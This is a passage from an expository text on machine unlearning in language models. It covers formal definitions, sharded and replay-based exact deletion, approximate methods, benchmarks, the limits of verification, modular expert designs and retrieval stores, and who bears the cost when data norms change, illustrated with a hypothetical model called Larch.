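The strict definition compares the altered model with one that was never trained on the letters. The full training dataset is $D$. The forget set, $F$, is the precisely specified part of $D$ whose influence the company must remove, here the 130,000 letters. The retain set, $R$, is the rest of $D$.

Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data give different models. The definition therefore compares the probabilities of ending up with one model or another. Write $\Theta_R$ for the model that comes from training on $R$ alone, and $\Theta'$ for the model that comes from training on $D$ and then unlearning $F$. Unlearning is exact if, for every set $M$ of possible models,

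$$\Pr[\Theta' \in M] = \Pr[\Theta_R \in M]$$

$M$ might be the set of all models that recite a certain letter. If one retrained model in a thousand would recite it by chance, then one unlearned model in a thousand may do so too. As Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning*, the developer doesn't have to retrain from scratch as long as the procedure gives the same probabilities as retraining would.

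Approximate unlearning allows a stated gap. The most common version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one person's data can affect a result. It requires

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in M] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in M] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ swapped. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how many times likelier an outcome may become, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small extra allowance on top. If both are zero, unlearning is exact. Suppose 1% of retrained models would recite the letter. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, at most about 1.2% of unlearned models may do so. With $\varepsilon = 5$ the multiplier is 148, so the limit rises above 100% and promises nothing. A developer who advertises "certified" unlearning should therefore publish both numbers. The swapped inequality also rules out a model that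 avoids the letter's subject so conspicuously that a user could guess something had once been there.

Yoon and colleagues note that other distance measures are possible, as long as they always compare the unlearned model with one retrained on the retain set. The unlearned model must lose any skill that the retrained model would lack, along with the text.

### Ways of blocking an answer

Most of the methods that developers call unlearning in language models have an aim other than removing data. Yoon and colleagues sort these methods by intent. The table applies their categories to an example in which a user asks Larch about one patient's illness.

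| Method | What the developer does | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood suppression | Trains the model to give the original wording a low probability | Some other answer |
| Obfuscation | Scrambles the model's internal signals on this subject | A vague or garbled answer |
| Editing | Trains the model to state a different fact | A wrong answer, given confidently |
| Refusal | Trains the model to say that it doesn't know | A polite refusal |
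| Filtering | Leaves the weights alone and checks questions or answers on the way through | A blocked message |

All of these are suppression in the broad sense, because they change what users see without removing what the letters contributed to the model. That may be all a patient wants, but the company shouldn't tell her that it has removed her letter.

### Training in separate shards

Retraining Larch after every withdrawal would be exact and very expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper exact method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

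1. The developer divides the dataset into $S$ separate shards, so that each item is in only one.
2. The developer trains one model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Within a shard, the data arrives in slices. The software trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and saves the weights before it adds each new slice.
4. To answer a question, all $S$ models make a prediction, and the software takes a majority vote or averages the predictions.
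5. To delete an item, the developer finds its shard, goes back to the weights saved before its slice arrived, and retrains that one model from there without the item.

With 20 shards, a single deletion affects a twentieth of the data. The saving shrinks quickly when many deletions arrive together. Each deletion misses a given shard with probability $1 - 1/S$, so $k$ randomly scattered deletions all miss it with probability $(1 - 1/S)^k$. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

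$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^k\right)$$

| Deletions, with 20 shards | Shards to retrain if scattered | Shards to retrain if all are in one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 1 |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding sped up retraining only when there were fewer than about three deletion requests per shard. For 20 shards, that limit is 60 requests, by which point about 19 of the shards would already be expected to need retraining.

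Withdrawals that follow a norm change are usually clustered, because people tend to object to a particular source or type of consent form. The committees' ruling would force the company to retrain all 20 shards if it had spread the clinic's letters evenly among them, but only one if it had kept the letters together. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a version of this idea for a company that operates in several countries, where users in some places are more likely to request deletion. They saved further time by grouping the data that was more likely to be deleted.

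In experiments with 20 shards of 50 slices each, deleting data was 4.63 times faster than retraining for a classifier trained on purchases and 2.45 times faster for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, deletion was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by more than 19 points, although starting from an already trained model recovered much of the lost accuracy. Each small model is trained on too little data to learn a difficult task well.

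This is a serious obstacle for a model like Larch. Each of 20 models would train on about 5% of the text, and the company would have to run all 20 for every answer. Grouping by source makes the voting worse, because if one shard holds all the medical letters, the 19 models trained on other shards can outvote the only model trained on drug histories. A developer also can't convert an existing model to SISA, because the data has to be separated from the first training step.

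### Exact methods from autumn 2026

S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, tried to reduce the number of shards each removal request affects and the loss of accuracy. Before training, they estimate each item's influence and group similar items, so that items likely to be removed together share a shard. They report that a typical request then affects two to five of ten shards, compared with eight or nine under random assignment. When a shard's model is retrained, it also learns to imitate the averaged predictions of the untouched shards' models, which partly makes up for the data it isn't trained on.

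Because of that imitation, the shards are no longer isolated. If shard 7 was trained to imitate shard 3 and someone later withdraws data from shard 3, shard 7 may still carry a trace of that data. S K and colleagues therefore retrain every shard that learned from the affected one, directly or through others. They guarantee that no deleted item enters the new computation, but they don't claim that the result has the same distribution as full retraining would give, so the system isn't exact in the sense defined above. The gain in speed is also doubtful. Unlearning times were within about 7% of those for ordinary SISA, even though fewer shards needed retraining. The largest model had 11.2 million weights.

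In October, Tavory, Gade and colleagues at Meta took a different approach in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026). It extends a method that works for the one-weight model of repair times in the previous section. If the company stores the total (500 hours) and the number of jobs (100), it can delete a nine-hour job by subtracting nine from the total and one from the count. The result, $491/99$, is exactly what retraining would give. For harder predictions, the system uses a small random sample, about 0.5% of the data, to set a basic model and a set of bins for similar items. Each bin stores totals and counts of the basic model's errors, which the system uses to correct its predictions. The system can delete an item outside the sample by subtracting it from its bins, but it must rebuild everything to delete an item in the sample.

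One version removes an item's label, but the unlabelled item still influences the bins. Its accuracy was within two percentage points of SISA's on 11 of 15 datasets, and for tasks with few categories its expected deletion time was 4 to 483 times shorter. This version would suit an annotator who withdraws her labels while the photographs remain available. If a patient withdrew her letter, the company would need the less accurate version that removes the whole item.

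This method also fails for large withdrawals. With a 0.5% sample, 139 scattered deletions have an even chance of including at least one item from the sample, and 130,000 are practically certain to. The system also predicts only categories and numbers, not text. It often relies on a ready-made encoder, and the deletion doesn't cover the data used to train that encoder.

### Replaying a logged training run

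Developers can keep a single ordinary model if they record its training in enough detail to repeat it. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) built a system that writes a 32-byte record for every small batch. The record holds the random seed, the learning rate (the size of the training step), the step number, the batch length, a marker for the end of a group of batches, and codes for checking the order of the items and detecting damage. A separate file lists the items in each batch. The system also saves the full state of training at intervals.

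To delete some items, the system returns to the last state saved before any of them appeared and repeats the training from there. It replaces each deleted item with a zero-weight dummy, so every other item keeps its place, seed and learning rate, and the deleted text doesn't need to be kept.

X compared the result with a separate run that also gave the items zero weight but still had the original data store. For a Pythia model with a random 5% of the data deleted, all 2,775,208,960 of the model's weights matched exactly. The optimizer state, the running averages that the training software uses to adjust its steps, also matched exactly. Smaller Pythia and Llama models gave the same result. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug in that code could have affected both and gone undetected.

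Exactness here means matching the model that training would have produced with blanks in place of the deleted items. If a developer instead removes the items and closes the gaps, the batches change and the final weights differ, as X confirmed on the smallest model. Both are reasonable meanings of "the model without this data", so a contract or court order should specify which it requires.

The cost depends on when the deleted items first appeared. If $m$ items are scattered at random through a run, they cut it into $m + 1$ stretches of equal average length, and the system can skip only the stretch before the earliest item. The expected share of training to repeat is therefore about

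$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

The share of the run that must be repeated is half for one deleted item, 95% for 20 and 99.5% for 203. In X's test on the largest model, replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run took 3,183. Grouping helps here too. In a test where all the deleted items came late, only 41% of the steps had to be repeated from the nearest saved state. If the letters had all appeared in the last tenth of Larch's training, the company would have to repeat only about that tenth.

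The log for the largest model takes up only 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for a saved state, but the developer has to store many of these states. The developer also has to start logging when training begins, so the method can't help with Larch as the company trained it in 2024. X tested the method only on single graphics processors, with one deletion request per run, and on further training of existing models. Large developers train on thousands of processors, where the order of arithmetic operations can vary, and nobody has shown that exact replay works there.

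### Pushing text out of the weights

The company has neither shards nor a log, so it might turn to approximate methods that start from the finished weights. In gradient ascent, the simplest, the developer runs the usual training step on the forget set with the sign reversed:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\nabla L(w_t, F)$$

One way to remove text from a trained model is to reverse ordinary training, adjusting the weights to make the text less likely. The main problem, as Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) explain in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, is that this procedure has no natural stopping point. The text's probability can always fall further, and the model soon gets worse at unrelated text because it uses the same weights for both.

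Negative preference optimisation adds a brake. Let $\rho$ be the letter's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one. The method multiplies the gradient-ascent step by

$$\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1 + \rho^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly the brake comes on. At the start $\rho = 1$, so the factor is 1 and the step is the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, by the time the letter has become a hundred times less likely, the factor is about 0.02 and the weights hardly move. Developers usually combine either method with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on the retain set.

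These methods make certain text unlikely without specifying what the model should write instead, and the developer has to guess when to stop. Di Gennaro and colleagues propose stopping once the original next word is no longer much more probable than its closest alternatives at most positions in the text. This limits how likely the model is to recite the passage. If the correct word has a probability of at most 0.5 at 45 of 50 positions, the chance that the model produces all 50 words when given the opening is below one in 35 trillion. However, the limit covers only that exact passage. Larch could satisfy it and still reveal the patient's illness in different words, or summarise drug histories as well as before.

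### What the tests compare

TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, so a model can't have learned the facts anywhere else. Researchers train a model on all of them, unlearn a portion such as 10%, and compare the result with a model retrained without that portion. For each model, they measure the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones, then test whether the two sets of scores could come from the same distribution. This follows the definition closely, but Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and count any failure to give the original answer as success.

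The MUSE benchmark tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, using six criteria. For privacy, it tests whether an outsider can tell that certain text was in the training data, and compares the result with that of a model retrained without that text. For memorised wording and facts, it measures how much the model's answers overlap with the originals, and less overlap scores better. This can reward the wrong result, because a model that refuses every question scores perfectly, while a retrained model scores worse for getting some answers partly right from general knowledge.

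X ran the TOFU benchmark on a Llama model after an exact deletion, and the scores hardly changed. This shows that a developer can remove data perfectly and see almost no change in a test of the model's answers. The result doesn't discredit the benchmark, because the original training may have taught the model little about TOFU's fictional authors, and X had no matching control.

A low score can also be temporary. Further training can bring supposedly forgotten material back. Yoon and colleagues cite studies showing that quantization, a routine compression that stores the weights less precisely, can do the same. In *SoK*, a review of 187 works, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this "shallow" forgetting. In an experiment with an image classifier, they slightly adjusted the weights after deletion. Models that had gone through gradient ascent or some other approximate methods then recovered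 the lost category differently from a retrained model. Certified methods did better in theory, because Zhang and colleagues could prove a limit on how much such small changes bring back. Developers regularly fine-tune and compress models, so a test on the day of deletion isn't enough.

### Removing data does not control outputs

Even perfect removal may disappoint the person who asked for it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it does:

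- **Blocking an answer doesn't remove the data behind it.** A law that requires removal from the training data may not accept a filter.
- **Removing data doesn't block the answer.** A model that never had a phone number may still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and still have photographs of children in Spiderman costumes.
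- **A model is more than its outputs in a test.** A user may supply a few facts about a patient, and the model may infer her illness from what it learned about similar people.
- **Controlling outputs doesn't control their use.** Someone can put a harmless-looking answer to harmful use.
- **Unlearning has side effects.** Taking out one set of facts can change answers about others.

CommonCanvas, an image generator, shows how hard it is to decide what belongs in a forget set. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but some were personal photographs that happened to include Mickey Mouse, and the model can draw something very like him. To prevent this, they might have had to remove pictures of other cartoon mice as well. The fishing community's council could have the same problem if forum members had mentioned the fishing ground in their posts.

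Yoon and colleagues conclude that researchers should use "machine unlearning" only for removing the influence of a defined forget set, with a retrained model as the standard. They accept that blocking dangerous or private answers is valuable but want other names for it. Some researchers would prefer to keep the broad term and add qualifiers, such as "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would accept this if each qualifier came with a definite guarantee. One objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a very large model for comparison. They answer that a developer can use a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint, and say so. This seems right, because the cost of retraining doesn't change what unlearning is meant to achieve.

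Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue almost the reverse. They think a person should prefer a model that was trained on her data but is guaranteed not to reveal private facts about her over one that never had the data but may still reveal them. They argue that retrained models can still produce unwanted content, and that similarity to a retrained model is weak evidence of how a model will behave, because a tiny change in the weights can change the outputs a great deal.

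That last point applies to methods that measure the distance between two lists of weights, but not to the definition with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, which covers every set of models, including the set of models that recite a given letter. If retrained models rarely recite it, models that meet the definition with small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ rarely will either. The alternative they propose is a statistical limit on how often bad outputs occur, and such limits usually assume that future questions resemble those in the test. A limit of one leak in 10,000 answers would also allow 1,000 leaks a day in a service that gives 10 million answers a day.

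Still, their question is a good one, and the answer depends on what the person is complaining about.

### Which complaints each method answers

| Complaint | Suppression | Exact removal | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient fears that Larch will reveal her illness | Helps while the block holds | Helps, unless Larch can infer it from other data | Some risk in either case |
| A patient objects that nobody asked her | Doesn't help | Ends the use of her letter | The choice she lost in 2024 |
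| The council wants the fishing ground kept secret | Helps while the block holds | Helps if no other source gives the location | Anyone already told still knows |
| A novelist objects to imitations of her character | Helps with the obvious ones | Often fails, because other people have drawn and described the character | Imitations the filter misses |
| An author wants payment | Doesn't help | Stops further gains from her book | The fee for past use |
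| Forum users object that Larch draws away their visitors | Helps only if Larch stops answering repair questions | Helps a little if the whole forum goes | The visitors already lost |
| A speaker's family wants the company to admit a wrong | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | The admission |

The guarantee that Alkhatib and colleagues prefer would suit a patient who fears exposure, and she may not care how the company achieves it. European law has accepted this approach for search engines. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google should hide certain results from searches within the EU, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. But a filter, like the consent registry, protects the patient only while the company controls the model. The filter may also need to store the facts it blocks, which would not suit a patient who wants the company to hold less of her information.

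If a patient objects that she never agreed to share her letter, even a perfect filter doesn't resolve her complaint, because Larch still works better for having trained on it. Resolving it requires removing the letter's influence from the model. Bogen and colleagues note that if consent is the main issue, it may not matter that a retrained model can still infer things about her from data that others agreed to share. Approximate removal is harder to judge. It seems a fair response to a complaint about one letter among 200,000 if the developer can prove that the resulting model is close to one retrained without the letter, but gradient ascent without such a proof isn't.

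Removing data from a model does not compensate the author or give the family an apology. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that the same information may also survive in the caches, search indexes and stored memories of the products built around the model.

Like quarantine, suppression suits a new norm that may not last, because the company can lift a filter in a day. For the clinic's letters, the company could filter outputs immediately and exclude the letters from the next full training run, provided it set a date for that run and kept to it.

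### Why weights cannot prove that data was never used

The patient who asked for removal will want to know that it happened, but she can't confirm it from the new weights. In the model of repair times, for example, if the deleted job took exactly five hours, the average of the other 99 is still five, so the weight is the same whether or not that job was in the data.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that with neural networks, too, different datasets can lead to the same model. In principle, a developer could therefore claim to have unlearned data without changing any weights. Alkhatib and colleagues cite the same line of work to argue that a dishonest owner could produce a false training history, with different data in each batch but the same weights at the end. Passing output tests doesn't prove unlearning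 either. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, found that a model can pass them without having changed internally.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can verify only that the developer used a particular procedure. Evidence for that has to come from the training process. X's log contains the right information, but as X acknowledges, someone who controls both the log and its hashes can replace them together. A hash of the log given to an outside body in 2024, before anyone knew which letters would be in dispute, would be much harder to fake. The auditor could then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training run.

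## Models built from separable parts

The clinic's letters are hard to remove from Larch because training mixed them into the same weights as everything else. A developer who expects some sources to become contested can keep each one out of the shared weights, in a separate part of the system that can be deleted later. In sharded training, these parts are whole models that vote on each answer. Other designs use expert modules, which are parts of one model that each learn from a single body of data, or store the material outside the weights.

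### How FlexOlmo trains experts separately

FlexOlmo is a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that organisations can contribute to without handing over their data. It adapts a common design called a mixture of experts. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different words, and a feedforward part, which processes each word separately. In a mixture of experts, each layer has several feedforward parts, called experts, and a small router selects which to use for each word. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data, so no expert corresponds to any one source.

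Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, train the experts separately instead:

1. Ai2 trains an ordinary model with 7 billion weights on public web text.
2. Each data owner downloads this public model and adds a second expert to every layer, starting from a copy of the public one.
3. The owner trains only the new expert on its own data. The public expert and the attention parts stay frozen.
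4. The owner also trains a row of numbers for the router, which indicates what kind of text the new expert is for. The row starts as an average of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of 1,000 of the owner's documents.
5. Ai2 collects the experts and stacks their rows to make the router.

The experts work together because each was trained to work with the same frozen public model. In a smaller test with three data owners, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 when the owners trained their experts without that shared model.

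For a word that the model represents as a list of numbers $x$, the router gives expert $i$ the score $s_i = r_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $r_i$ is the expert's row. The number $b_i$ is a small handicap on every expert except the public one. Shi and colleagues added it because an owner's expert competes only with the public expert during training, but with all the others in the finished model. The layer's output is then

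$$y = \sum_i p_i\,M_i(x), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $M_i(x)$ is what expert $i$ produces. The full model has eight experts and uses the four with the highest scores.

Suppose a small version has only a clinic expert, a public expert and a forum expert, and uses all three. For the word "dosage" they score 2, 1 and 0, so their shares of the output are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the clinic leaves, the developer deletes the clinic expert and its row, without any retraining. The public and forum experts' shares then become 73% and 27%.

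Since no other expert learned from the clinic's letters, the result is the same model that the others would have assembled if the clinic had never taken part, which meets the strict definition of exact unlearning. An optional last step weakens this guarantee. To improve the router, each owner can use its private data to pick out similar public documents, and Ai2 then tunes all the router's rows together on these documents. If the clinic later leaves, the remaining rows are still slightly influenced by its letters. The full model's average score was 52.4 with this step and 51.3 without it, so keeping the strict guarantee lowers the score by about one point.

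### What the FlexOlmo tests showed

The seven restricted datasets were news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Ai2 assembled most of them itself as stand-ins, so the tests did not involve seven real organisations. The finished model had 37 billion weights, and the team tested it on 31 tasks.

Shi and colleagues report that FlexOlmo achieved an average relative gain of 41% over the model trained only on public data. But the average score in their full results rises from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of about 24%, so the higher figure must come from a different way of averaging. Much of the gain is in mathematics, which went from 8.2 to 48.5, and code, which went from 1.1 to 17.2. Across the other nine categories, the average rose from 50.8 to 56.7, or about 12%. FlexOlmo also beat the best earlier method of merging separately trained models by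 10.1%.

Keeping the data apart lowered quality somewhat. In the smaller test, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a mixture of experts trained on all the same data at once, with twice the compute, reached 51.5. With the same compute as FlexOlmo, and therefore only half the data, the jointly trained model scored 46.3.

The team tested opting out on only the news dataset. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. The result is encouraging, but news was a rather easy case because the public model alone scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model. Ai2 (2025) quotes its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, as saying that an owner could opt out "without any major damage at inference time". That seems doubtful for mathematics, where no other expert scored above 13.6 on its own. The more useful an expert is, the more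 pressure there will be to keep it running after its owner objects.

An expert can also leak its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how many each could complete almost word for word. The public model completed 0.1%, the mathematics expert alone 1.6%, and FlexOlmo with that expert 0.7%. For private data, the team recommends training the expert with differential privacy to limit such leaks.

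### The Danish adaptation

Danish Foundation Models, a project developing open Danish language models, adopted FlexOlmo because hospitals, universities and public bodies hold text they can't share. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the project found that FlexOlmo's experts were too big. Each is about as large as a standalone model, so a system with many contributors would not run on its partners' machines.

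Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, shrank each owner's expert by subtracting the public expert's weights and storing a compressed version of the difference. Their best mixture averaged 47.18 with 10.75 billion weights, compared with 45.46 for full-size experts with 33.27 billion. Reasoning tasks generally needed larger experts than knowledge tasks.

The tests used six experts that Ai2 had published, not text from Danish hospitals. They show that the smaller design works, but they do not yet show that institutions will contribute to it or manage to withdraw.

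### Modules for topics and abilities

FlexOlmo requires someone to divide the data before training. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) argues that such divisions are often ambiguous, carry human bias and make the model less flexible. In the EMO model, the router chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every word in the document uses only experts from that pool. Groups of experts come to specialise in topics that nobody specified. Keeping only the most relevant quarter of the experts for a subject lowered scores by about one percentage point.

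This is a better way to find topics, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to withdraw their data. If Larch worked this way, a plumbing manual and forum posts about taps would train many of the same experts, so the company could not delete the forum's contribution without losing the manual's.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, a method for separating a model's abilities so that a developer can offer some of them, such as virology skills, only to trusted users. The developer adds small modules to an ordinary model and directs most of what the model learns from virology texts into one of them. Other modules hold subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics. With the virology module on and the others off, models of up to 5 billion weights performed much like models trained without the other subjects' texts. But in the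 main experiment, half of the batches of specialist text also updated the shared weights, so switching off a module removes most of an ability but not all the influence of the texts behind it. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

### Keeping material in a searchable store

A developer can also leave contested material out of training and supply it through retrieval. When a user asks a question, software searches a store of documents and adds the best matches to what the model reads. If Larch looked up the fishing community's stories this way, the company could delete a story from the store without changing any weights.

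Removing a part works only if the model hasn't learned the same facts elsewhere. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, examined a model trained to look up facts in a database instead of memorising them. In 12,228 tests, they deleted a fact and asked for it with the database switched off. The model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time, so its weights held almost none of these facts.

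More answers survived deletion when the database was on. The rate was 0.7% with the model's original database and 13.6% with databases that Raeesi and Roed had filled with near-duplicates. An answer might survive if someone deletes the entry for the capital of the United States but leaves another that gives Washington as the seat of its government. The council would face the same problem if the company deleted a story that names the fishing ground but kept one that describes the route there. Whether deletion works depends mostly on how thoroughly the person running the database searches for related entries.

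Deleting an entry also may not fully remove it. Many stores use a vector index, which holds an embedding of each entry and links it to similar ones. A search follows these links and scores each entry it reaches by its closeness to the question. Removing an entry would break some of the routes, so the software often just marks it as deleted and hides it from the results.

Culatana and Li (2026), in *Beyond Output Filtering*, tested this in Faiss, a software library for such searches, using an index of 114,516 entries. After they marked 70% of the entries as deleted, the filter that hides deleted entries did not reduce the number of comparisons. In each of the 100 searches they traced, Faiss scored at least one deleted entry. No deleted entry appeared in the results, so users could not have noticed. Faiss stopped scoring deleted entries only when they rebuilt the index from the remaining ones.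 *MERIT* (2026) likewise notes that entries marked as deleted can still use up computation, and that some compliance procedures require physical removal.

Scoring a hidden entry doesn't reveal a patient's illness to anyone, so it matters little if she fears only exposure. But if the company has told her that it no longer uses her letter, it has told her something false, because its software may still compare new questions with the letter. Hidden entries also carry some risk of exposure. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can stay on disk, where someone with access to the files may be able to reconstruct part of the original. The paper proposes encrypting each entry and destroying the key on deletion.

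### Deleting a memory key

MUNKEY, a method presented in *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar idea to image classifiers. It gives every training image its own entry in a memory. Each entry has a key, which a frozen image encoder calculates from the image, and a set of numbers that the classifier learns for that image during training. To classify a new image, the software finds the entries with the most similar keys and combines their predictions. To make the classifier forget an image, the developer deletes its entry.

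Deletion takes practically no time, while the other methods in the comparison took from 23 seconds to over half an hour. After removing 10% of the images, the team compared the resulting model with a MUNKEY model retrained without them. Across four measures of accuracy and privacy, the average difference was 0.56 percentage points for everyday photographs and 1.27 for pictures of skin disease. The best rival methods differed from their own retrained versions by 2.71 and 2.93 points, respectively.

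However, the classifier also has ordinary weights, which were trained on all the images, and deleting an entry doesn't change them. Training encourages the model to store the details of each image in the memory, but Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that nothing formally guarantees this. When they switched off the memory, an outsider could hardly tell from the remaining weights which images the classifier had been trained on. This is good evidence that the details of single images are gone, but not that the classifier has lost a general skill it gained from many of them. If the clinic withdrew 130,000 scans, the weights would probably keep much of what the classifier had learned from them. The frozen encoder may also have been trained on the images, unless the developer trains one on separate data.

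### Choosing the boundaries in advance

Suppose the company had built Larch in 2024 as a public base with four experts, one for each source. How well this design would work in 2030 depends on which norm has changed.

| Later norm | Material it affects | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The fishing community has authority over its recordings | The whole of the oral history expert | Delete that expert |
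| Only patients who received the leaflet gave valid consent | 130,000 letters in the clinic expert | Retrain that expert on the other 70,000 |
| Nobody may train on a person's medical history without her agreement, whoever wrote it down | The letters, forum posts about injuries, memoirs among the books, some of the elders' stories and parts of the base | Find the passages and retrain everything |

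The first norm covers data that the company had already separated, so the company can comply in an afternoon. The leaflet ruling covers only part of one expert's training data. The company still avoids a lot of retraining, because it can leave the other three experts and the base model unchanged. In FlexOlmo, each owner trained its expert on 50 billion tokens (words or word fragments), a twentieth of the public model's training data.

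The third norm affects passages in every part of Larch, so dividing it by source gives the company almost no advantage, even if those passages make up only 1% of each part. A patient who wants everything about herself removed has the same problem on a smaller scale, since she may also have posted on the forum, and her brother may have mentioned her illness in a memoir.

Ai2 concedes that FlexOlmo's modular structure was only as useful as the categories drawn in advance. Smaller modules are a partial answer. The company could have trained one expert for patients who received the leaflet and another for the rest. But it would have had to guess which facts would later matter, and the number of groups grows quickly with each fact added. Ten yes-or-no facts about each letter give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible groups, so 200,000 letters would leave an average of about 195 in each. That is too few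 to train a useful expert, even though a provenance record can easily hold ten facts about a letter.

Some sources are too small even without splitting. At 150 words a minute, the 900 hours of oral history come to about 8 million words, while the smallest of FlexOlmo's restricted datasets had 9.9 billion tokens. A searchable store would suit the recordings better, and the company could delete one family's stories without touching the others.

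The modules also give control to whoever counts as the data owner. The clinic could withdraw its expert, but a patient would have to persuade the clinic to do it. Reddit restricted access to its data in 2023, and FlexOlmo's Reddit expert learned from an earlier copy. Ai2 had used another AI model to rewrite that copy as exam-style questions. Deleting the expert would satisfy the company, but users who wanted only their own posts removed would need someone to trace those posts through the rewritten questions.

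### The contested material in the shared base

Shi and colleagues treat the public model's training text as free for anyone to use without restrictions, but it comes from Common Crawl, and many people whose work is in that archive, such as fan-fiction writers, would disagree. The team used an automatic classifier to move news and creative writing from the base into separate experts, but classifiers make mistakes, so some stories probably remain in the base.

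An objection to data in the base takes the most work to address, because every owner trained its expert to work with that particular public model. If Ai2 retrained the base without the fan fiction, the owners would have to retrain their experts, and some might no longer have their data or want to take part. A cautious developer could build the base only from old books and text whose authors had given permission, but that base would be weaker, and people might still come to reject the terms of that permission.

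### Switched off, deleted and copied

Switching off a module doesn't destroy it. In GRAM, raising a module's weight from zero to one restores its ability to the normal level. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), which describes a system for controlling who may use which experts, explicitly distinguishes disabling from erasing. It guarantees that a private expert takes no part in an unauthorised request, but doesn't claim to erase anything the public weights already contain.

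This makes modules well suited to quarantine. The company could switch off the clinic expert on the day of the ruling and restore it if the committees changed their minds. If a patient objects to the company holding her letter in any form, the company has to delete the expert, its backups and its row in the router. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that FlexOlmo's router rows start as averages of the owners' private data, so a leftover row could reveal something about the letters even after the expert is deleted.

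Copies are harder to deal with. Pirchert and colleagues made their small experts from Ai2's published weights, without the original data. If Ai2 deleted its Reddit expert, the compressed Danish version and every copy that other people have downloaded would still work.

A developer that controls all the descendants can plan for this. *FederatedFactory* (2026) proposes a design in which each participant contributes a small model that generates artificial training examples. When a participant leaves, the server deletes its generator and the examples it produced, then retrains the final classifier. Larch's company could do the same with its own later models if it had recorded which of them learned from the clinic expert's answers. It could only ask the firm with the repair app to do so, unless their contract already required it.

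## Who should bear the cost when the rules change

If the repair firm deletes everything its app learned from the clinic expert, it loses money, although it broke no rule when it built the app. Suppose that in 2030 a parliament goes further than the ethics committees and forbids companies to run any model trained on patients' letters without the patients' specific consent. Retraining Larch without the letters would cost, say, €20 million. Either somebody pays that, or the patients put up with the continued use of their letters.

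### Four ways to divide the loss

| Answer | What happens to Larch | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering: the new rule exempts what already exists | It runs unchanged, and only new models must comply | The patients, and rivals who have to pay for consent when the company didn't |
| Transition period: the rule reaches existing models at a later date | It runs unchanged until 2032, when the company must retrain or replace it | The patients for two years, then the company, unless it would have replaced Larch by then anyway |
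| Compensation: somebody pays the losing side | The company retrains at public expense, or keeps Larch and pays the patients | Taxpayers in one case, the company in the other |
| Disgorgement: a wrongdoer gives up its gains | The company deletes Larch or hands over the profit it made from the letters | The company, and often its customers |

Of these answers, only disgorgement assumes that somebody broke a rule. If the company had taken its books from a pirate library, a court could reasonably leave it worse off than a rival that obeyed the law, because otherwise piracy would be profitable. But the company bought and scanned its books, as the standards of 2024 allowed. A new duty to pay authors may still cost it a lot, but the cost isn't a punishment, and nobody needs to prove the company guilty before imposing it.

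### Kaplow's case against protecting investors

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued against protecting those who invested under the old rules, though that is most people's first instinct. He observed that uncertainty about what a government will do is much like other business uncertainty. A firm that builds a factory may lose money because tastes change or a rival invents something better, and normally nobody compensates it. The prospect of loss gives the firm a reason to think ahead, and it loses that reason if the government promises to cover losses from legal change.

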